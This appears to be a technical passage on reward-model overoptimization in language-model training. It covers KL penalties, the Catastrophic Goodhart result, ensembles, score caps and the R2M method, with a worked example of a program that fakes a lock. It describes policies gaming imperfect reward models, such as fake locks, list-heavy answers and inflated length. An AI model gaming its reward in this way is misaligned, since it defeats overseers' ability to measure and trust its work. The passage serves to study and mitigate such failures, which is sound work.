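Suppose five reward models score two programs for the same prompt. All five give a familiar program 0.8. They give an unfamiliar program 1.5, 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which averages 0.9, so the unfamiliar program wins. The variance of its scores is 0.208. If the team subtracts half the variance from the average, the unfamiliar program's score drops to 0.796 and the familiar program wins. If the team uses the lowest of the five scores instead, the unfamiliar program gets 0.3 and loses by 0.5.

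Suppose the plain program's true reward is 0.8. If the unfamiliar program declares a lock but never acquires it, and its true reward is 0.3, the penalty has prevented a loss of 0.5. If its lock works and its true reward is 1.2, the penalty has prevented a gain of 0.4. The five scores are the same in both cases. Accepting the program raises the expected true reward only if the chance that it is good exceeds 0.5/(0.4 + 0.5), or 56%. If the loss from a bad program were ten times as large, the chance would have to exceed 93%.

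### Staying close to the starting policy

Early stopping works if training ends before the reward model starts making serious errors. Nobody knows in advance when those errors will start. A team can take a KL limit from an earlier run whose outputs experts did judge, or stop when a second reward model's scores begin to lag behind the first's. The second method misses errors that both models share.

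A KL penalty penalizes an output more the rarer it was under the starting policy, so it penalizes a working lock and a fake one equally if they were equally rare. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the labelled outputs generally don't come from the starting policy, so staying close to that policy doesn't guarantee staying close to the labelled outputs.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when a KL penalty can guarantee good results if the score is the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy leaves almost all outputs unchanged and occasionally produces one with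 an enormous score.

The table shows the approximate KL cost of raising the average score by 10 points in this way.

| Probability of a score above t under the starting policy | Scores above 1,000 in 1% of outputs | Scores above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |

When the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, the policy can raise its average score by a given amount with less change from the original model if it aims for more extreme scores. If errors produce those scores, true reward stays about where it was, because at least 99% of the outputs haven't changed. The title "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this failure and to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

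The paper also proves that weakening the penalty raises average true reward without limit if errors and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. For example, if both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward.

The bad result shows only that such a policy exists. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both score and KL. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by about 0.02.

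#### Which condition fits outputs above the labels

Light-tailed errors are plausible there, at least for reward models like these. In the seat-selling example, the error on a lock is only one point. But it is not plausible that the errors are independent of quality, because a reward model with missing labels is accurate inside the labelled range and unreliable above it.

Whether that dependence does harm is a matter of where the errors are. In a counterexample from the paper, true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exactly right except for mediocre outputs, those between −1 and 1, which get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores now come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. However high the team sets the bar, the average true reward of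 what passes approaches a ceiling of 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but with normal errors it is 1.)

If the random errors instead affected only outputs above 1, any output scored above 1 would really be that good. The policy would still find good outputs, although the reward model would rank them badly. Random errors on outputs better than any labeled one are therefore less dangerous than errors on mediocre outputs of an unfamiliar kind, such as the program with the fake lock. The reward model might instead consistently underrate the best outputs, for example by subtracting a point for a lock. A KL penalty makes this problem worse, because it also pulls the policy back towards the plain program.

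The heavy-tailed failure is thus probably not the main danger when labels are missing, but the reassuring theorem doesn't apply either.

### Lowering scores where reward models disagree

Ensembles looked close to a solution in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used them to label pairs of outputs. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the scoring layer. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

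When the best of up to 12,500 samples was chosen, ensembles improved final true reward over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a variance penalty as in the example above, prevented over-optimization entirely. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. An ensemble can therefore allow a weaker KL penalty, which blocks less of the policy's improvement.

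The true reward in these experiments was a neural network, which may extrapolate more like the ensemble than a human expert would. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results. When they picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Reinforcement learning still produced habits that every ensemble member scored highly. About 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, but about half of the trained policy's answers were, and its summaries doubled in length.

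Mixing models from different developers isn't a reliable fix. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four language models, including the policy itself, on solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the averaged reward kept rising.

#### Why the members can all be wrong together

Five reward models built on the same pretrained model may well all deduct a point for a lock, even though no label covers locks. A penalty for disagreement then changes nothing, because the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but disagree too little far from the training data, where they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

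Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose every member gives an extra point for tidy comments. The scores are the same whether or not tidy comments deserve the point, so only outside evidence about quality can show whether the members are overrating them.

They also give a formula for how much an ensemble is worth. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

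J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.0. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs in which the members share most of their network. They save computation, but sharing may also raise the correlation. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to true reward if the averaged score is close to it, and averaging can't remove an error that every member makes.

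Measuring ρ requires a check on true quality. If a team uses one stronger model as that check, the model's mistakes look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that using two checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge, avoids this.

A reward model's scores for one prompt include an arbitrary constant, so two members of an ensemble can rank every output identically and still seem to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. If the reward models are already trained, a team can instead subtract each member's average score over a group of outputs to the same prompt before comparing members.

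### Capping scores

A cap gives the same score to every output that would otherwise score above it. This suits a team that trusts its reward model up to the best labelled output and no further. Suppose that output is better than 90% of what the starting policy writes, and the team sets the cap there. Under the assumptions of the earlier win-rate calculations, hard optimization at β = 0.005 gives these results:

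| Reward model's errors | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Win rate 0.995 | Win rate 0.947 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | Win rate 0.905 | Win rate 0.947 |
| Bad outputs hold the top 1% of scores | 86% of the policy's outputs are bad ones of this kind | 9.5% are |

The cap lowers the win rate by about five points if the reward model ranks the top outputs correctly, and raises it by about four if the reward model ranks them in reverse order. It helps mainly against exploits, which can no longer outscore a decent output. It doesn't help an excellent output that the reward model scores below the cap.

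The constant differs from prompt to prompt, so a single cap for all prompts makes little sense. The team can instead cap each prompt's scores at the score of its best labelled output or, if it has no labels, at a high percentile of the starting policy's scores on that prompt. Once all outputs to a prompt reach the cap, their scores are equal and training on that prompt stops.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but they warn that it can be a problem when extreme outcomes matter. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

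### Letting the reward model follow the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which keeps updating the reward model during training without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. An added attention layer picks out information from these states and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the output. The reward model's own representation always keeps at least 60% or 70% of the weight, depending on the policy.

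After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for each prompt as a preference pair. It trains only the added layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs, which takes little computation. A second training term widens the differences between scores within each group, because the scores tend to become nearly identical late in training.

On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 21.9% to 24.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 25.4%. Retraining only the scoring layer on the reward model's own scores gave 31.0%, so roughly half of the gain seems to depend on the hidden states.

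#### Quality or drift

The policy's hidden states contain information about both the policy's drift and the quality of its responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that the states for the same text change as the policy trains, which is a sign of drift. They also found that two preferred responses have more similar states than a preferred and a rejected one, which suggests that the states also reflect quality. With the Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 test pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and information about drift alone would hardly explain that gain.

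But those pairs come from an existing dataset, not from the improved policy, and there is no evidence that their responses are better than the ones the reward model learned from. R2M's method of making training pairs is a serious weakness once the policy's outputs are better than any the labelers judged. If the reward model wrongly lowers a program's score for using a lock, that program is more likely to become the rejected output, and training then reinforces the mistake. The term that widens score differences preserves the order of the scores whether or not it is right. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point than ordinary training did.

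The paper's theorem doesn't resolve this. It gives R2M a smaller upper bound on error than an ordinary reward model, but the part of the bound that grows with drift is the same for both. The advantage comes entirely from assuming that the added states point at least partly towards the true preference, which is in doubt for outputs better than any the labelers judged. A team could check this by running the held-out-by-quality test on the reward model before and after R2M's updates.

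### Choosing how far to go

A team can start by measuring the share of current pairs in which both outputs are better than the best labelled one. This takes a few hundred expert comparisons, which may be obtainable even when thousands of training labels are not. A team that can't get even those should assume the share is high. If the share is below about a third, most pairs still include at least one output within the labelled range, and training can continue with the usual KL penalty. The one-third threshold is a judgement that nobody has tested.

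Above a third, the choice depends on the held-out test result and on how much harm an undetected error would do. The comparison model in the table was trained on both strong and weak pairs.

| Accuracy on pairs from the stronger generator | Errors are easy to notice and undo | An undetected error does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the comparison model's | Train until the policy matches that generator | Do the same, with a penalty for disagreement among separately pretrained reward models |
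| Clearly lower, but above chance | Train a little further with a stronger KL penalty | Cap scores and check the highest-scoring outputs for exploits |
| About chance | Cap scores | Stop |
| Below chance | Stop | Stop |

If accuracy on the strong pairs is about chance, capping the reward loses almost no useful information, because the ranking above the cap was mostly noise. A cap can still leave exploits in nearly a tenth of the outputs, as in the calculation above, which is too many if each exploit does serious harm. If accuracy is below chance, excellent outputs may score below the cap, so capping isn't enough. R2M is worth adding only if it improves accuracy on these pairs.

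Suppose a policy writes seat-selling programs as good as the best of 16 old samples. In 71% of its pairs, both programs are better than any that were labelled. In the earlier held-out test example, the reward model ranked 62% of such strong pairs correctly and the comparison model 70%. Selling the same seat twice is costly and hard to catch in advance, so the team should cap scores at the level of the best labelled program. A program with a fake lock then can't outscore a plain one that reaches that level, but the policy will learn to write working locks only if something else rewards them, such as a load test.
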